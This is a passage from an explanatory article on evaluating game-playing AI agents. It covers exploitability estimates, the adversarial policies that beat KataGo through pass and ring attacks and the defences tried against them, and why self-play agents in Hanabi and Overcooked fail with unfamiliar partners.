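The UCT version won 51.7% of 2,048 games against the CFR version, a tie within the margin of error. Against a simple fixed opponent, the UCT version won 85.5% of games and the CFR version won 78.5%. Yu then tested both against a form of local best response that was given the probability of each of its opponent's possible moves. It won 83.6% of games against the UCT version and 49.6% against the CFR version.

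The CFR version was safe only while it randomized its moves. When it always played its most probable move, as it did in Yu's routine tests, the best response won 77.7%. The opponents in those tests didn't adapt, so they couldn't exploit its predictability.

Yu describes the randomized CFR version as "unexploited", but that is true only of this attacker. The attacker valued moves using the agent's own estimates of who was winning, so it shared the agent's misjudgements, including the network's excessive optimism early in games, which Yu identified. It also chose its team exactly as the agent would. On a public ladder, the agent's rating settled between 1350 and 1400, with a brief peak of 1492 that put it just inside the top 500. Hundreds of human players were therefore rated above it, although ladder results also depend on which teams people bring.

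### Training an opponent against a frozen agent

Local best response needs a quick way to value positions, which in poker relies on knowledge of the game. A more general approach is to learn the best response. Researchers freeze the agent and use ordinary reinforcement learning to train a new agent, often called an *exploiter*, to beat it. Because the frozen agent never changes, it is part of the environment, and the exploiter doesn't have to adapt to a changing opponent as it would in self-play.

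*Approximate Exploitability* (2022, first released in 2020) combined this kind of learning with a search through possible future moves. It tested the method in several two-player zero-sum games, against targets that included agents based on AlphaZero. Later teams trained opponents that beat superhuman Go programs.

Pokémon agents were just as vulnerable. In *VGC-Bench*, Angliss, Cui and colleagues (2025) trained agents on sets of 1, 3, 10 and 30 Pokémon teams and picked the highest-rated agent from each group. The one-team agent had won games against a player who had qualified for the World Championships. The researchers then trained exploiters against all four agents, starting each exploiter from a policy that imitated human players, because one that starts by playing at random may rarely win and so have little to learn from. After 3 million training steps, the exploiters won about 100%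 of their games.

The top-rated one-team agent had already shown a weakness in ordinary matches, losing 83 of 100 games to a lower-rated agent. That agent in turn lost to a third agent that the top-rated one beat easily. Angliss and colleagues define exploitability by the worst pairing of teams, so the figures for agents trained on several teams don't necessarily mean that an exploiter could win with any team.

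### Why a failed search proves little

Any opponent's average result against an agent is a lower bound on what the best opponent could achieve. If σ is the exploiter that training happened to find, then in a symmetric zero-sum game

v(σ, π) ≤ max over all σ′ of v(σ′, π) = exploitability of π.

A successful exploiter is therefore conclusive evidence of a weakness, apart from the luck involved in a finite number of games. In VGC-Bench, the bound is already close to its maximum, a 100% win rate. A failed exploiter is much harder to interpret. The agent may be close to equilibrium, or the exploiter may have trained too briefly, used the wrong algorithm or missed a winning strategy.

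Lisý and Bowling also tested LBR on a player that always calls, which shows how far a bound can fall short. The best possible opponent wins about 50 big blinds a hand from that player. LBR won 49 when it waited until the last two rounds to bet, 34 when it could bet throughout, and nothing when it could only fold or call. Against the program that distinguished all its cards, LBR lost 536 thousandths of a big blind per hand when restricted to the program's own bet sizes. A full best response using those sizes would have won 90 thousandths.

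Exploiters partly succeeded against Solly, an agent for the bluffing game Liar's Poker. Players bid on how many of a given digit all the players hold in total, and can challenge each other's bids. Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reasoning*, trained Solly by self-play. For a small three-player version, they then trained exploiters against frozen copies of Solly saved at different stages of its training, with each exploiter facing two copies. The exploiters won about 1.0 unit a round, out of a maximum of 2, against a Solly that had trained for only 10,000 steps, but only about 0.25 against much later versions.

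Solly's self-play score couldn't have revealed this improvement, because this game is zero-sum too. The remaining 0.25 units also show that Solly had not reached an equilibrium.

How much more a better exploiter could win is unknown. Dewey and colleagues trained each exploiter for a million steps and found that a network with layers four times as large did no better. Network size is therefore probably not what limits the exploiter, but longer training or a different algorithm might still help. In the two-player game, an exploiter won 56% of 1,000 hands against Solly, and expert human players won 52% of 100 hands. The human sample is too small to show whether the exploiter found weaknesses the experts had missed.

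A claim that an agent resisted exploitation should therefore include how much effort went into trying to exploit it. *NashPG* specifies 10,000 training updates for a new exploiter at each checkpoint in its larger games. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026), which studies very large groups of agents, runs three methods against the same target, gives each 50,000 practice runs and reports the best result. It calls this result "estimated exploitability" because the true value could be higher. Such searches can take longer than the training did. In *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians for games* (2026), training an agent for a multi-step game took less than 4 hours, and estimating its exploitability took up to 12.

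Giving every agent's exploiter the same budget makes a comparison fairer, but it doesn't guarantee the right ranking. One agent's weakness may take longer to find than another's, as Act1's changing position in the poker results suggests.

### Where the measure breaks down

A best response assumes perfect knowledge of the agent's policy and an agent that never reacts to being exploited, advantages few real opponents have. Exploitability also doesn't measure how well an agent does against weak players. The uniform rock-paper-scissors player only breaks even on average against someone who always plays rock, and a poker player that folds every hand scores better on exploitability than the competition programs. Rudolph and colleagues argue that in complex games, agents with low exploitability do tend to win reliably in practice, but the definition doesn't guarantee it.

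Outside zero-sum games, a low score may not be desirable. In the Prisoner's Dilemma described earlier, the average gain from switching is 1 when both players cooperate and 0 when both defect. Mutual defection therefore gets the better score, although it leaves both players worse off.

In a cooperative game, exploitability can miss the problem altogether. In the earlier game where two players must both pick A or both pick B, two copies that always pick A have an exploitability of zero, even though either would fail with a partner who always picks B. Looking for the worst possible partner doesn't help either, because a partner can always ruin the score by refusing to match.

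In games with three or more players, exploitability can miss an agent's weakness to cooperating opponents, even when the game is zero-sum. Suppose three people each choose heads or tails, and anyone who is the odd one out pays 1 unit to each of the others. If all three choose at random, nobody can gain by switching alone, so exploitability is zero. But if two of them secretly agree to pick the same side, the third is the odd one out half the time and loses an average of 1 unit a round, even though the third player's policy was part of an equilibrium. Solly's exploiters always played alone against two copies of it, so their winnings don't measure how much two cooperating opponents could win from it.

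Averaging over players can also hide a weak position. Fan and Farina point out that if n players would gain ε on average by switching strategies, a single player could still gain as much as nε. In a game with unequal roles, a low average may therefore hide one role in which a player would gain a lot by switching.

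## How were Go programs trained by self-play beaten?

In 2019, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained exploiters against simulated humanoids that had learned competitive games by self-play. The exploiters could often win just by provoking small changes in the humanoids' movements. But the humanoids played below human level, which was perhaps the only reason they were vulnerable. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) tested that explanation on KataGo, then the strongest Go program available to the public.

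### KataGo and its strength

Go players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to control more of the board than the other. A player captures a connected group of stones by filling all of its *liberties*, the empty points next to it.

KataGo chooses its moves with a neural network and a search. The network gives a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of who will win. The search uses both to explore promising sequences of moves. Researchers measure the size of a search in *visits*, roughly the number of positions it examines before each move. In self-play training, the network learns to predict the result of the search and the winner of the game. The search usually finds better moves than the network alone, so imitating it improves the network, which then improves later searches. The version that Wang and colleagues attacked had trained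 on about 57 million games.

Without any search, this version played like a weak professional. Wang and colleagues estimated that it became superhuman at around 128 visits, and that at 512 visits its Elo rating would be over 600 points above that of the world's top player. These estimates come from a chain of comparisons. An older program, ELF OpenGo, had won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals, and KataGo was stronger than ELF OpenGo. They depend on the assumption that strength is transitive, which is reasonable for predicting KataGo's results against ordinary opponents.

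### Training an adversary

Wang and colleagues trained an exploiter, which they call an *adversary*, against a frozen KataGo. Like any other player, the adversary could only place stones or pass. Its one advantage was that the researchers could run KataGo's network on any position they liked, though they couldn't use its weights. Anyone who can run a copy of a program has this kind of access.

The adversary was trained much like KataGo, with two main changes. It learned only from its own moves, because its task was to beat KataGo rather than imitate it. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. A self-play program uses its own network to predict its opponent's moves, which makes sense only if the opponent is a copy.

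The adversary's network started from random settings, so it first trained against earlier, weaker versions of KataGo. Whenever it won often enough, the researchers moved it to a stronger version or, later, to a version that searched further.

### Passing too early

The first adversary exploited the way a game ends. Play stops when both players pass in succession. People then agree on which stones cannot avoid capture and remove them before counting, but the computer rules in this experiment omit that step. With few exceptions, every stone left on the board counts as alive, and an empty area scores only if it borders stones of a single colour.

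The adversary secured one corner and left weak stones scattered through KataGo's much larger area. KataGo passed without capturing them, the adversary passed too, and the adversary won when the score was counted. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo's network estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5% after its last move and predicted a win by an average of about 135 points, when it was one move away from losing by 86.

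This adversary trained with 0.13% as much computation as KataGo and won 99.9% of their games when KataGo played without search. It stopped working once KataGo searched with 32 visits or more.

KataGo had trained under the scoring rules used in these games, and Wang and colleagues had turned off its settings for human-style play. Both facts count against the suspicion of some observers that KataGo lost on a technicality, by passing when the game was already won, as a person would.

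The researchers then blocked KataGo from passing until its only remaining moves were inside its own secure territory. The adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched program. But the patch also forced KataGo to play in some positions where passing was the only good option, and another adversary learned to set up those positions.

### Encircled groups

Wang and colleagues repeated the attack on the patched program and found a more serious weakness. It involves a group of stones that forms a closed ring. They call it the cyclic attack, but "ring attack" avoids confusion with the cyclic games described earlier. It works as follows:

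1. The adversary places a small group of stones that looks dead.
2. KataGo surrounds the group, and its surrounding stones join up into a ring.
3. The adversary slowly surrounds the ring from the outside, while KataGo plays elsewhere.
4. The adversary fills the ring's last liberties and captures all of it, which decides the game.

In one game that a Go expert analysed, the adversary began building the inner group at move 20, and KataGo could still have saved its ring until move 189. According to the expert, even a player with a few months' experience might have found the saving move. KataGo's estimate of its own chances typically stays above 99% for most of the game and often collapses one move before the capture. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the position may have been lost for many moves by then.

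The new adversary won all 1,048 games against the patched KataGo playing without search. When KataGo used 4,096 visits, far above the superhuman threshold, the adversary won 95.7% of games against the patched version and 97.3% against the original.

David Wu, KataGo's creator, suggests that the network follows the group's connections around the ring without detecting that it has returned to its starting point. It would then count the same liberties several times and rate the group as very safe. Wang and colleagues found some evidence that the ring itself is the problem. In one position, they changed the colour of a single stone, which broke the ring without changing the winner or the best move, and KataGo's evaluation changed dramatically.

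Rings like this are rare in normal play, so KataGo got little practice with them by playing copies of itself. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) also tried training an adversary that started as a copy of KataGo. Its win rate stayed flat for 50 million training steps, by which point other adversaries had made clear progress. Longer training might have changed that, but an opponent that starts out playing like KataGo may have trouble finding KataGo's blind spots.

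Games between copies can expose a blunder if they start from the right position. Wang and colleagues built a board on which Black can always win by following a simple rule, which is to connect any two of its groups that White threatens to separate. When KataGo played both sides, Black lost 40% of the time. The researchers could recognize these losses as a weakness only because they already knew that Black should win.

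### A beginner that beats KataGo

Neither adversary is good at Go. One of the paper's authors, a novice, beat both. The ring adversary also played more than 2,300 games on KGS, a public Go server, where it ranked about 17 kyu, a novice's level. The results are therefore non-transitive, since the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and even amateurs beat the adversary.

Wang and colleagues had looked for such a cycle from the start, because an opponent could also beat KataGo simply by being a better Go player. The comparison with people is imperfect because the adversary's search predicted its human opponents' moves as if they were KataGo's. Wang and colleagues doubt that this made much difference, because their adversaries often did poorly even against other versions of KataGo.

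The spinning-top picture described earlier suggests that cycles become rarer among the strongest players. KataGo is among the strongest by ordinary measures, yet it is in a cycle with a program that plays like a beginner. A tournament among strong players could easily have missed this cycle.

### Other programs and human attackers

Without further training, the ring adversary won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, two other strong programs. These rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat either program, and the adversary was still using KataGo's network to predict both programs' moves.

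People transferred the attack far more successfully. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and one of the paper's authors, studied the adversary's games and then used its strategy without a computer's help. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against a version of KataGo that was the strongest bot available on the Go server KGS at the time, and also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that lead would be virtually certain to beat anyone. Other players have since used the attack against several programs, including FineArt, whose code isn't public. An attacker can therefore develop a strategy on an open program and use it against a closed one.

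Rings may not be the only serious weakness in programs of this kind. The learned best response in *Approximate Exploitability* won 90% of its games against a version of AlphaZero playing without search, and 65% when AlphaZero searched with 800 visits. In a discussion of *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, one of the researchers behind the KataGo attack argued that the best response probably exploited a different weakness, because the published example didn't look like the capture of a large ring.

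### Three defences

In December 2022, Wu began starting 0.08% of KataGo's self-play training games from ring positions. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of its 50 games against the updated program at 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the updated versions, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

Tseng and colleagues tested three defences, training new adversaries against each one:

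- **Practice on known positions.** This was KataGo's own defence, after a year or more of further training. The new adversaries found more ring attacks, as well as a "gift" attack in which KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and a rule against repeating positions stops it from recapturing. After Wu added examples of these attacks to the training, the gift adversary's win rate fell from 91% to zero, and that of one ring adversary fell from 65% to 3%. Yet another ring adversary then beat the improved program.
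- **Repeated rounds of attack and defence.** For nine rounds, KataGo trained against the latest adversary in 18% of its games and against itself in the rest. After each round, the adversary trained against the improved KataGo. With a modest amount of search, the final program beat all the adversaries it had trained against, but not the next one.
- **A different kind of network.** KataGo used a convolutional network, which builds its view of the board from small neighbourhoods and so might struggle with large rings. The researchers trained a new program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board more directly. It played at about the level of a top professional and won two of three games against professionals.

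The table shows how often new adversaries won when the defended program used different amounts of search. A dash marks a combination omitted here.

| Defended program | New adversary | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift attack | 91% | – | – |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring attack | – | 65% | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring attack | – | 75% | 56% |
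| After nine rounds | Ring attack, ninth-round adversary | – | 59% | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Ring attack, separately trained adversary | 81% | 4% | – |
| Vision transformer | Ring attack | – | – | 78% |

Even the lower win rates are remarkable for such a crude strategy. A strong amateur playing normal Go would have practically no chance of winning 27% of games against KataGo.

The defences did make attacks harder. The separately trained adversary in the fifth row almost stopped winning once the program searched further, and its training had stalled. Over the nine rounds, training the adversaries also took about 18 times as much computation as training the defender against known attacks. But the defender improved mainly against the attacks it had seen. A person would respond to the different rings in the same way, whereas KataGo had to learn new variations separately.

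The transformer result makes it unlikely that convolutional networks are the sole cause. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play training a likely remaining cause, because playing an equally strong opponent that reasons the same way does little to encourage exploration. They also acknowledge that the problem could lie in deep learning more generally. Deciding between these explanations would require a comparably strong Go program that had learned by some other method.

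KataGo has since moved to transformers. In 2026, AI Sensei's *Transformers are here* announced that this Go-analysis service had adopted KataGo's new transformer network, and reported stronger analysis and "fewer misreads in complicated fights". This is progress in ordinary play, but it doesn't show whether a new adversary could beat the network. The transformer that Tseng and colleagues trained became more vulnerable to ring attacks as it grew stronger. KataGo's transformer might resist them better because its training was much longer and included years of practice on ring positions. Testing this would require training a new adversary against the new network, since the old ones could fail for the same reasons they failed against earlier updates.

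### How much do the objections matter?

The attacks start from an empty board, and KataGo chooses all of its own moves on the way to the losing position. A person can also set up the ring deliberately, so how often a position arises between copies doesn't limit how often an opponent can produce it. The positions are still rare, and KataGo had been in wide use since 2019 without anyone known to have exploited these weaknesses. Someone who uses it to study ordinary games can reasonably still trust most of its advice.

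Finding the ring attack also took about a million games against a program that never changed, and 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. Few attackers would put that much effort into beating a Go program. Still, a million games is less than 2% of the number KataGo trained on, and an earlier version of the adversary won 94% of games at 4,096 visits after using only 7.6% of KataGo's computation. Once someone has found the strategy, other people can learn it from game records. The stronger objection is that the opponent never changed. Tseng and colleagues suggest that a program that keeps updating while an attacker is learning might be harder to beat, but they didn't test one.

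More search makes KataGo harder to beat. The ring adversary's win rate against the original KataGo fell from 97.3% when KataGo used 4,096 visits to 82% at a million and 72% at ten million. The last two figures come from only 50 games each, so the true rate at ten million visits could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 84%. Wang and colleagues also examined ten positions in which KataGo had made the decisive mistake with 1,600 visits. With 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight of them.

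However, the adversary can adapt to search by setting traps that take longer to close. In games against KataGo with ten million visits, the capture came an average of 8.4 moves after the last chance to escape, compared with 6.4 in games against a weaker search. The researchers also gave KataGo a billion visits to find the right move in five positions from games it had lost with a million visits per move. It failed in all five, but using positions from lost games overstates how often such a search would fail. Even ten million visits takes more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, which makes search alone an impractical defence.

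### What follows for other AI systems

Robustness should have been easier to achieve in Go than in many other settings. The program was far better than any person, its opponent had only a limited set of legal moves, and self-play had given it millions of games against an opponent that was trying to win. If such a program can still make mistakes that a beginner would avoid, strong average performance doesn't rule out similar failures in other systems. Those failures matter more in systems such as self-driving cars and automated trading, where people may have an incentive to provoke mistakes or a rare failure could do serious harm.

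The results don't show that every AI system has a weakness this severe or this easy to reproduce. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs might be unusually vulnerable. The most successful programs are also trained in similar ways, so failures across several of them are weaker evidence about systems that learn differently. Poker programs based on counterfactual regret minimization, and agents that train against a varied population of opponents, might be more robust, but these experiments didn't test them.

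A developer who fixes a weakness and reruns the old attack could see its win rate fall to zero, as happened with the gift attack in the defence experiments, while a new attack still wins most games. Testing a repaired system therefore requires attackers that can train against the repaired version, with enough time and computation to find a new attack.

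## Why do cooperative agents fail with unfamiliar partners?

A cooperative agent can fail even with a partner that is trying to help, whereas beating KataGo took an opponent trained specifically to beat it. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the difference with two small games. In the competitive game, the agent picks a move that should earn 3 points if its opponent replies well, but the opponent blunders and the agent gets 7. In the cooperative game, the agent picks a move that should earn 8 points if its partner gives the best reply, but the partner does something else and both get 1, the worst possible result. An equilibrium policy guarantees a minimum average payoff in a two-player zero-sum game, but cooperative agents have no such guarantee.

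The partner doesn't even have to make a mistake. Two competent agents can fail together because each has learned a different convention.

### The lever game

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* isolates the problem in a small game. Two players who can't communicate each pull one of ten levers. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9, but the players score only if they both pull the same one. The players share no names or numbers for the levers, so the nine 1-point levers are indistinguishable.

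An agent that trains with a copy of itself settles on one of the 1-point levers and scores 1.0 from then on. A separate training run usually settles on a different 1-point lever, so agents from two runs match about one time in nine and score 0.11 on average. They would score 0.9 if both pulled the lever that pays 0.9, which is the only one that both players can identify without an agreement.

Suppose each player pulls the odd lever with probability p and otherwise picks one of the other nine at random. Their average score is

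0.9p² + (1 − p)²/9,

which is 0.11 when p = 0 and 0.9 when p = 1, and never higher than 0.9 in between. A self-play test puts the two kinds of agent in the opposite order, 1.0 against 0.9. Self-play training that finds the highest score will therefore never choose the odd lever.

The odd lever works with strangers who have approached the problem in the same way, but it scores nothing with an agent that always pulls a 1-point lever. People could often use other cues, such as which lever is nearest the door, but the lever game deliberately leaves those out.

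### Conventions in Hanabi

In a two-player game of Hanabi, each player holds five cards that only the partner can see. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, numbered 1 to 5. The players try to build a stack of each colour in order, scoring a point per card, for a maximum of 25. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one or spends one of eight shared tokens to give a hint. To give a hint, the player names a colour or a number and points out all the partner's matching cards. Discarding a card earns a token back. The game ends early if the players make three wrong plays.

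With so few hints, players benefit from making each one mean more than it literally says. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two players who name a card's colour only when the card is playable, so "green" also means "play this". Human players use such conventions too, but an agent and its copy can settle on much stranger ones. In one pairing of independently trained agents, the first used a hint of a particular colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took it to mean "play your second card".

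*"Other-Play"* trained 12 agents with SAD, the leading learning method for Hanabi at the time. It used four network designs, with three random starting points for each. The agents scored an average of 23.97 with copies of themselves and 2.52 with one another.

### Other-Play

The paper's remedy, also called Other-Play, changes self-play training so that arbitrary choices stop working. It relies on a game's *symmetries*, the ways of relabelling the game that leave its rules and rewards unchanged. In the lever game, swapping any of the 1-point levers is a symmetry. In Hanabi, swapping colours is one, and five colours can be arranged in 120 ways. Training works as follows:

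1. The designer supplies a list of the game's symmetries.
2. At the start of each training game, the program gives each player its own random relabelling. A card that looks red to one player may look blue to the other.
3. The two copies play, and the program translates their actions back into the real game.
4. The agent learns from the result as in ordinary self-play.

Other-Play trains an agent with copies of itself that may see the colours relabelled. A private rule such as "red means discard your first card" then fails, because the other copy may see the red hint as blue. The hint's literal meaning survives, because the cards it points out still share a colour. If J(π, π′) is the score when π and π′ play together, ordinary self-play maximizes J(π, π), while Other-Play maximizes the average of J(π, φ(π)) over every relabelling φ. "'Other-Play' for Zero-Shot Coordination" proves that if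 one designer uses Other-Play and the players share no labels, the other designer can't do better than to use it too.

The researchers also tried an older technique in which the agent has to predict whether each of its own cards is playable or safe to discard. Average scores in two-player Hanabi were:

| Training method | With a copy | With independently trained agents |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
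| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The four methods' self-play scores are within 0.2 points of each other, so a self-play test would have shown almost no difference between them. Card prediction alone helped more than Other-Play did, probably because it encourages agents to act on what they know about their cards.

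The researchers then recruited 20 members of a board game club, who each played one game with an Other-Play bot and one with a strong self-play bot. With the Other-Play bot, people averaged 15.75 points and lost all their lives in 45% of games. With the self-play bot, they averaged 9.15 points and lost all their lives in 85% of games. Players kept their points when they lost all their lives, which the usual scoring rule doesn't allow. The sample is small, but the Other-Play bot did better on 15 of 20 decks and worse on only three. It scored only slightly higher than a bot that other researchers had programmed by hand in 2017, which averaged about 15 with people.

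The self-play bot had also done well in cross-play, scoring 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random starting point, more than twice its score with people. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) proposes pairing agents trained with different implementations of a method, to avoid relying on habits that runs of the same code share.

### Off-Belief Learning

Other-Play prevents only the conventions that depend on telling symmetrical things apart. Hinting a card's number to mean "play this" treats all the colours alike, so relabelling them doesn't disrupt the convention. Most Other-Play agents in Hanabi learned that convention, but one of the 12 in the original experiment learned to use colour hints. Hu and colleagues found that Other-Play agents averaged 22.81 points with a partner that used number hints and 4.05 with one that used colour hints.

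Their alternative, Off-Belief Learning, controls what a player may infer from its partner's moves. Suppose a player learns that one of its cards is green, and that 30% of the green cards it might be holding are playable. If the partner gives colour hints only for playable cards, the chance that this one is playable rises to 100%. If the partner chose the hint at random, the chance stays at 30%, because the hint says nothing beyond the card's colour. Off-Belief Learning starts from the second assumption:

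1. Take a starting policy that acts at random.
2. Train a *belief model*, a network that guesses a player's hidden cards from what the player has seen, assuming that everyone has followed the starting policy so far.
3. Train a new policy. On each turn, draw a possible hand from the belief model and imagine that the player holds it.
4. Simulate the next few moves from that imagined position, with both players using the new policy, and use the outcome to judge the action.
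5. To reach the next level, repeat the process with the new policy as the starting policy.

The level-1 policy treats past moves as random but assumes its partner will play sensibly from now on, so it can still learn to give useful hints. Hu and colleagues prove that each starting policy leads to only one new policy (for a fixed amount of randomness in its choices), so separate training runs should agree. The level-2 policy treats past moves as if a level-1 player had made them. This brings back some conventions, but they are the same in every run.

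They first tested the idea in a toy game. Alice can see whether a pet is a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess, earning 10 points if he is right and losing 10 if he is wrong. Alice can signal with a light without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob can see the pet. She can also end the game for 1 point. Self-play agents used the light and scored 10 with their copies. But "on" meant dog in some training runs and cat in others, so about half the pairings between runs scored −10. Off-Belief Learning agents removed the barrier and scored 5 with any agent trained with the same method. As with the odd lever, this choice works better with strangers but scores lower with a copy.

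In three-player Hanabi, Hu and colleagues compared ten training runs of each method. For the cross-play games, they combined agents from three different runs. They also used 113,900 games from the website Board Game Arena to build a bot that imitates people, and teamed it with one or two copies of each agent.

| Method | With copies | Across training runs | With the human-imitating bot |
|---|---|---|---|
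| Other-Play | **23.98** | 17.36 | 12.18 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 1 | 20.52 | 20.41 | 13.10 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 2 | 22.71 | 22.50 | **14.09** |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 3 | 23.19 | 22.85 | 13.96 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 4 | 23.38 | **23.02** | 13.88 |

Other-Play scores highest when paired with copies of itself, but lowest both across training runs and with the human-imitating bot. It beats level 1 by 3.5 points in self-play and trails it by 3.1 across training runs. With the bot, it trails level 1 by only 0.9, a little under twice the standard error, so level 2's 1.9-point lead over Other-Play is firmer evidence. Levels 3 and 4 did better than level 2 across training runs but no better with the bot, so learning to work with agents trained by the same method had apparently stopped helping with other partners.

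The differences were larger in two-player games. Other-Play scored 24.14 with a copy and 8.55 with the human-imitating bot, while level 4 scored 24.10 with a copy and 16.76 with the bot. Level 1, which uses no conventions, scored 20.92 with a copy. Conventions therefore seem to add only 3 or 4 of Hanabi's 25 points when agents share them, but agents that rely on the wrong ones can lose far more.

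The human-imitating bot is only a stand-in for people, since it always picks the move it rates most likely and doesn't learn its partner's habits. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) found a similar pattern with a bot of this kind. Agents with high self-play scores coordinated poorly with it unless their training had also kept them close to human play.

Even so, ordinary self-play training doesn't always produce incompatible agents. *A Generalist Hanabi Agent* (2025) describes a self-play agent that did about as well with agents from other training runs as with a copy of itself. *High entropy leads to symmetry-equivariant policies in Dec-POMDPs* (2025) set a new record for Hanabi cross-play between agents from different runs by giving self-play agents a larger bonus for acting randomly during training. Randomness makes it harder for an agent and its copy to settle on an elaborate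 private code. But in Yokai, another cooperative game, the amount of randomness needed seemed to make any coordination impossible.

### Overcooked

Hanabi limits communication so severely that it could be a special case. Carroll and colleagues studied a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks can see everything. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and deliver it for 20 points. Each of the study's five kitchens poses a different problem. In *Cramped Room*, the cooks easily get in each other's way, and in *Forced Coordination*, neither can make a soup alone.

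The researchers recorded pairs of people playing and trained two models to imitate them, each on a different half of the data. They trained a new agent with one model as its partner and kept the other for testing. Self-play agents did very well with copies of themselves but much worse with the test model, often no better than an agent that only imitated people. The agent trained with the first human model did considerably better with the test model.

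The self-play agents had learned very rigid habits. In *Asymmetric Advantages*, which has two pots, they used only the top one. A self-play agent would wait there for its partner to deliver the soup while the partner was filling the other pot. In *Coordination Ring*, where the cooks walk round a central counter, the agents usually relied on everybody going the same way round for a given task. People went either way, and the agents kept bumping into them until the people moved.

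Carroll and colleagues then paired each of 60 people with one type of agent. The agent trained with the human model did better than the self-play agents in three kitchens and about as well as the best of them in the other two, where its human model was poor. Overall the difference was statistically significant but smaller than in the simulations. The researchers suggest that people learned to work around the self-play agents' habits, which the simulated person used for testing couldn't do. In *Cramped Room*, for example, people figured out which route an agent kept taking and stayed out of its way. A test with a simulated person can therefore exaggerate how badly an agent does with real people, especially over several games.

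### Unfamiliar states or incompatible conventions?

An agent may get stuck with a new partner because it is in a situation that never came up with its copy, rather than because their conventions conflict. Carroll and colleagues considered this explanation but thought it unlikely. They had also tested a planning program that works out the best joint plan again after every move, so unfamiliar situations shouldn't be a problem for it. It still did much worse with the human model, largely because it planned as if its partner would move as efficiently as it did.

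Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, show that unfamiliar situations alone can cause failure. In their Button Game, Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons. Each button has two light bulbs, and the pet determines whether the odd-numbered or the even-numbered one lights up. Bob can tell from the bulb which pet Alice saw, whichever button she presses, so the players don't need to agree on a code. Self-play agents still failed with unfamiliar partners, because Bob had only learned about the bulbs that his own Alice used. A Bob trained with an Alice that pressed buttons at random scored perfectly with every partner.

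The researchers then tested how much of the gap in Overcooked had the same cause. They trained ten self-play agents per kitchen in the ordinary way, and another ten with extra starting positions. To find those positions, they had the agents play one another at intervals and saved every tenth state of the game. Each agent then practised from the saved states, always with a copy of itself. The table gives average scores with a copy and with the other nine agents:

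| Kitchen | Ordinary: copy | Ordinary: others | Extra positions: copy | Extra positions: others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

Two kitchens had almost no gap to begin with. In the other three, the extra positions cut the gap from 118 points to 71 in Coordination Ring (40%), from 61 to 8 in Forced Coordination (87%) and from 104 to 44 in Counter Circuit (58%). The three gaps combined shrank by 57%. Gessler and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar states explain most of the gap in Overcooked. That fits Forced Coordination very well, but more than half the gap remained in Coordination Ring, where agents can disagree about which way to walk. The reduction in the gap understates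 the benefit there, though, because scores with copies also rose, while scores with other agents more than doubled.

The percentages also don't cleanly separate the effect of unfamiliar states from that of conventions. The extra positions came from games among the same ten agents that later took the test, so each agent had practised in situations that its test partners tended to create. This practice might also have weakened an agent's own conventions, for example by teaching it to walk round the ring in both directions. Both effects would make the share due to unfamiliar states look larger than it is.

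Gessler and colleagues wanted a harder test of conventions, so they built new kitchens in which each cook sees only nearby squares and the recipe varies. In the "grounded coordination" kitchens, only one cook can see the recipe, and can pay to press a button that shows it to the other. The "test-time protocol" kitchens have no such button, but the cooks find out whether each delivery was correct. In the "demo cook" kitchens, one cook has to work out the recipe from the ingredients the other uses. The simpler kitchen of each type gave these results, with the score with a copy first and the score with other agents second:

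| Kitchen | Ordinary self-play | Extra starting positions | Other-Play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded coordination | 154 / −55 | 156 / −17 | 122 / 4 |
| Test-time protocol | 145 / −81 | 161 / −55 | 121 / −3 |
| Demo cook | 172 / 36 | 170 / 112 | 149 / 47 |

Self-play agents had learned codes such as putting a certain ingredient on the middle counter. With a stranger, they stalled or kept delivering the wrong soup, which loses points. In the first two kitchens, practice in more situations left most of the gap, because an agent can't learn from it what a stranger's code means. Such practice helped much more in the demo cook kitchen, perhaps because putting the right ingredient in the pot is a signal that needs no code. But in the larger version of that kitchen, scores with other agents rose only from 40 to 60.

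A small gap doesn't necessarily mean that an agent cooperates well. Gessler and colleagues also trained an agent with a pool of self-play agents and their earlier versions. In the simpler demo cook kitchen, it scored 22 with a copy of itself and 1 with the others.

### Varying the kitchens and the partners

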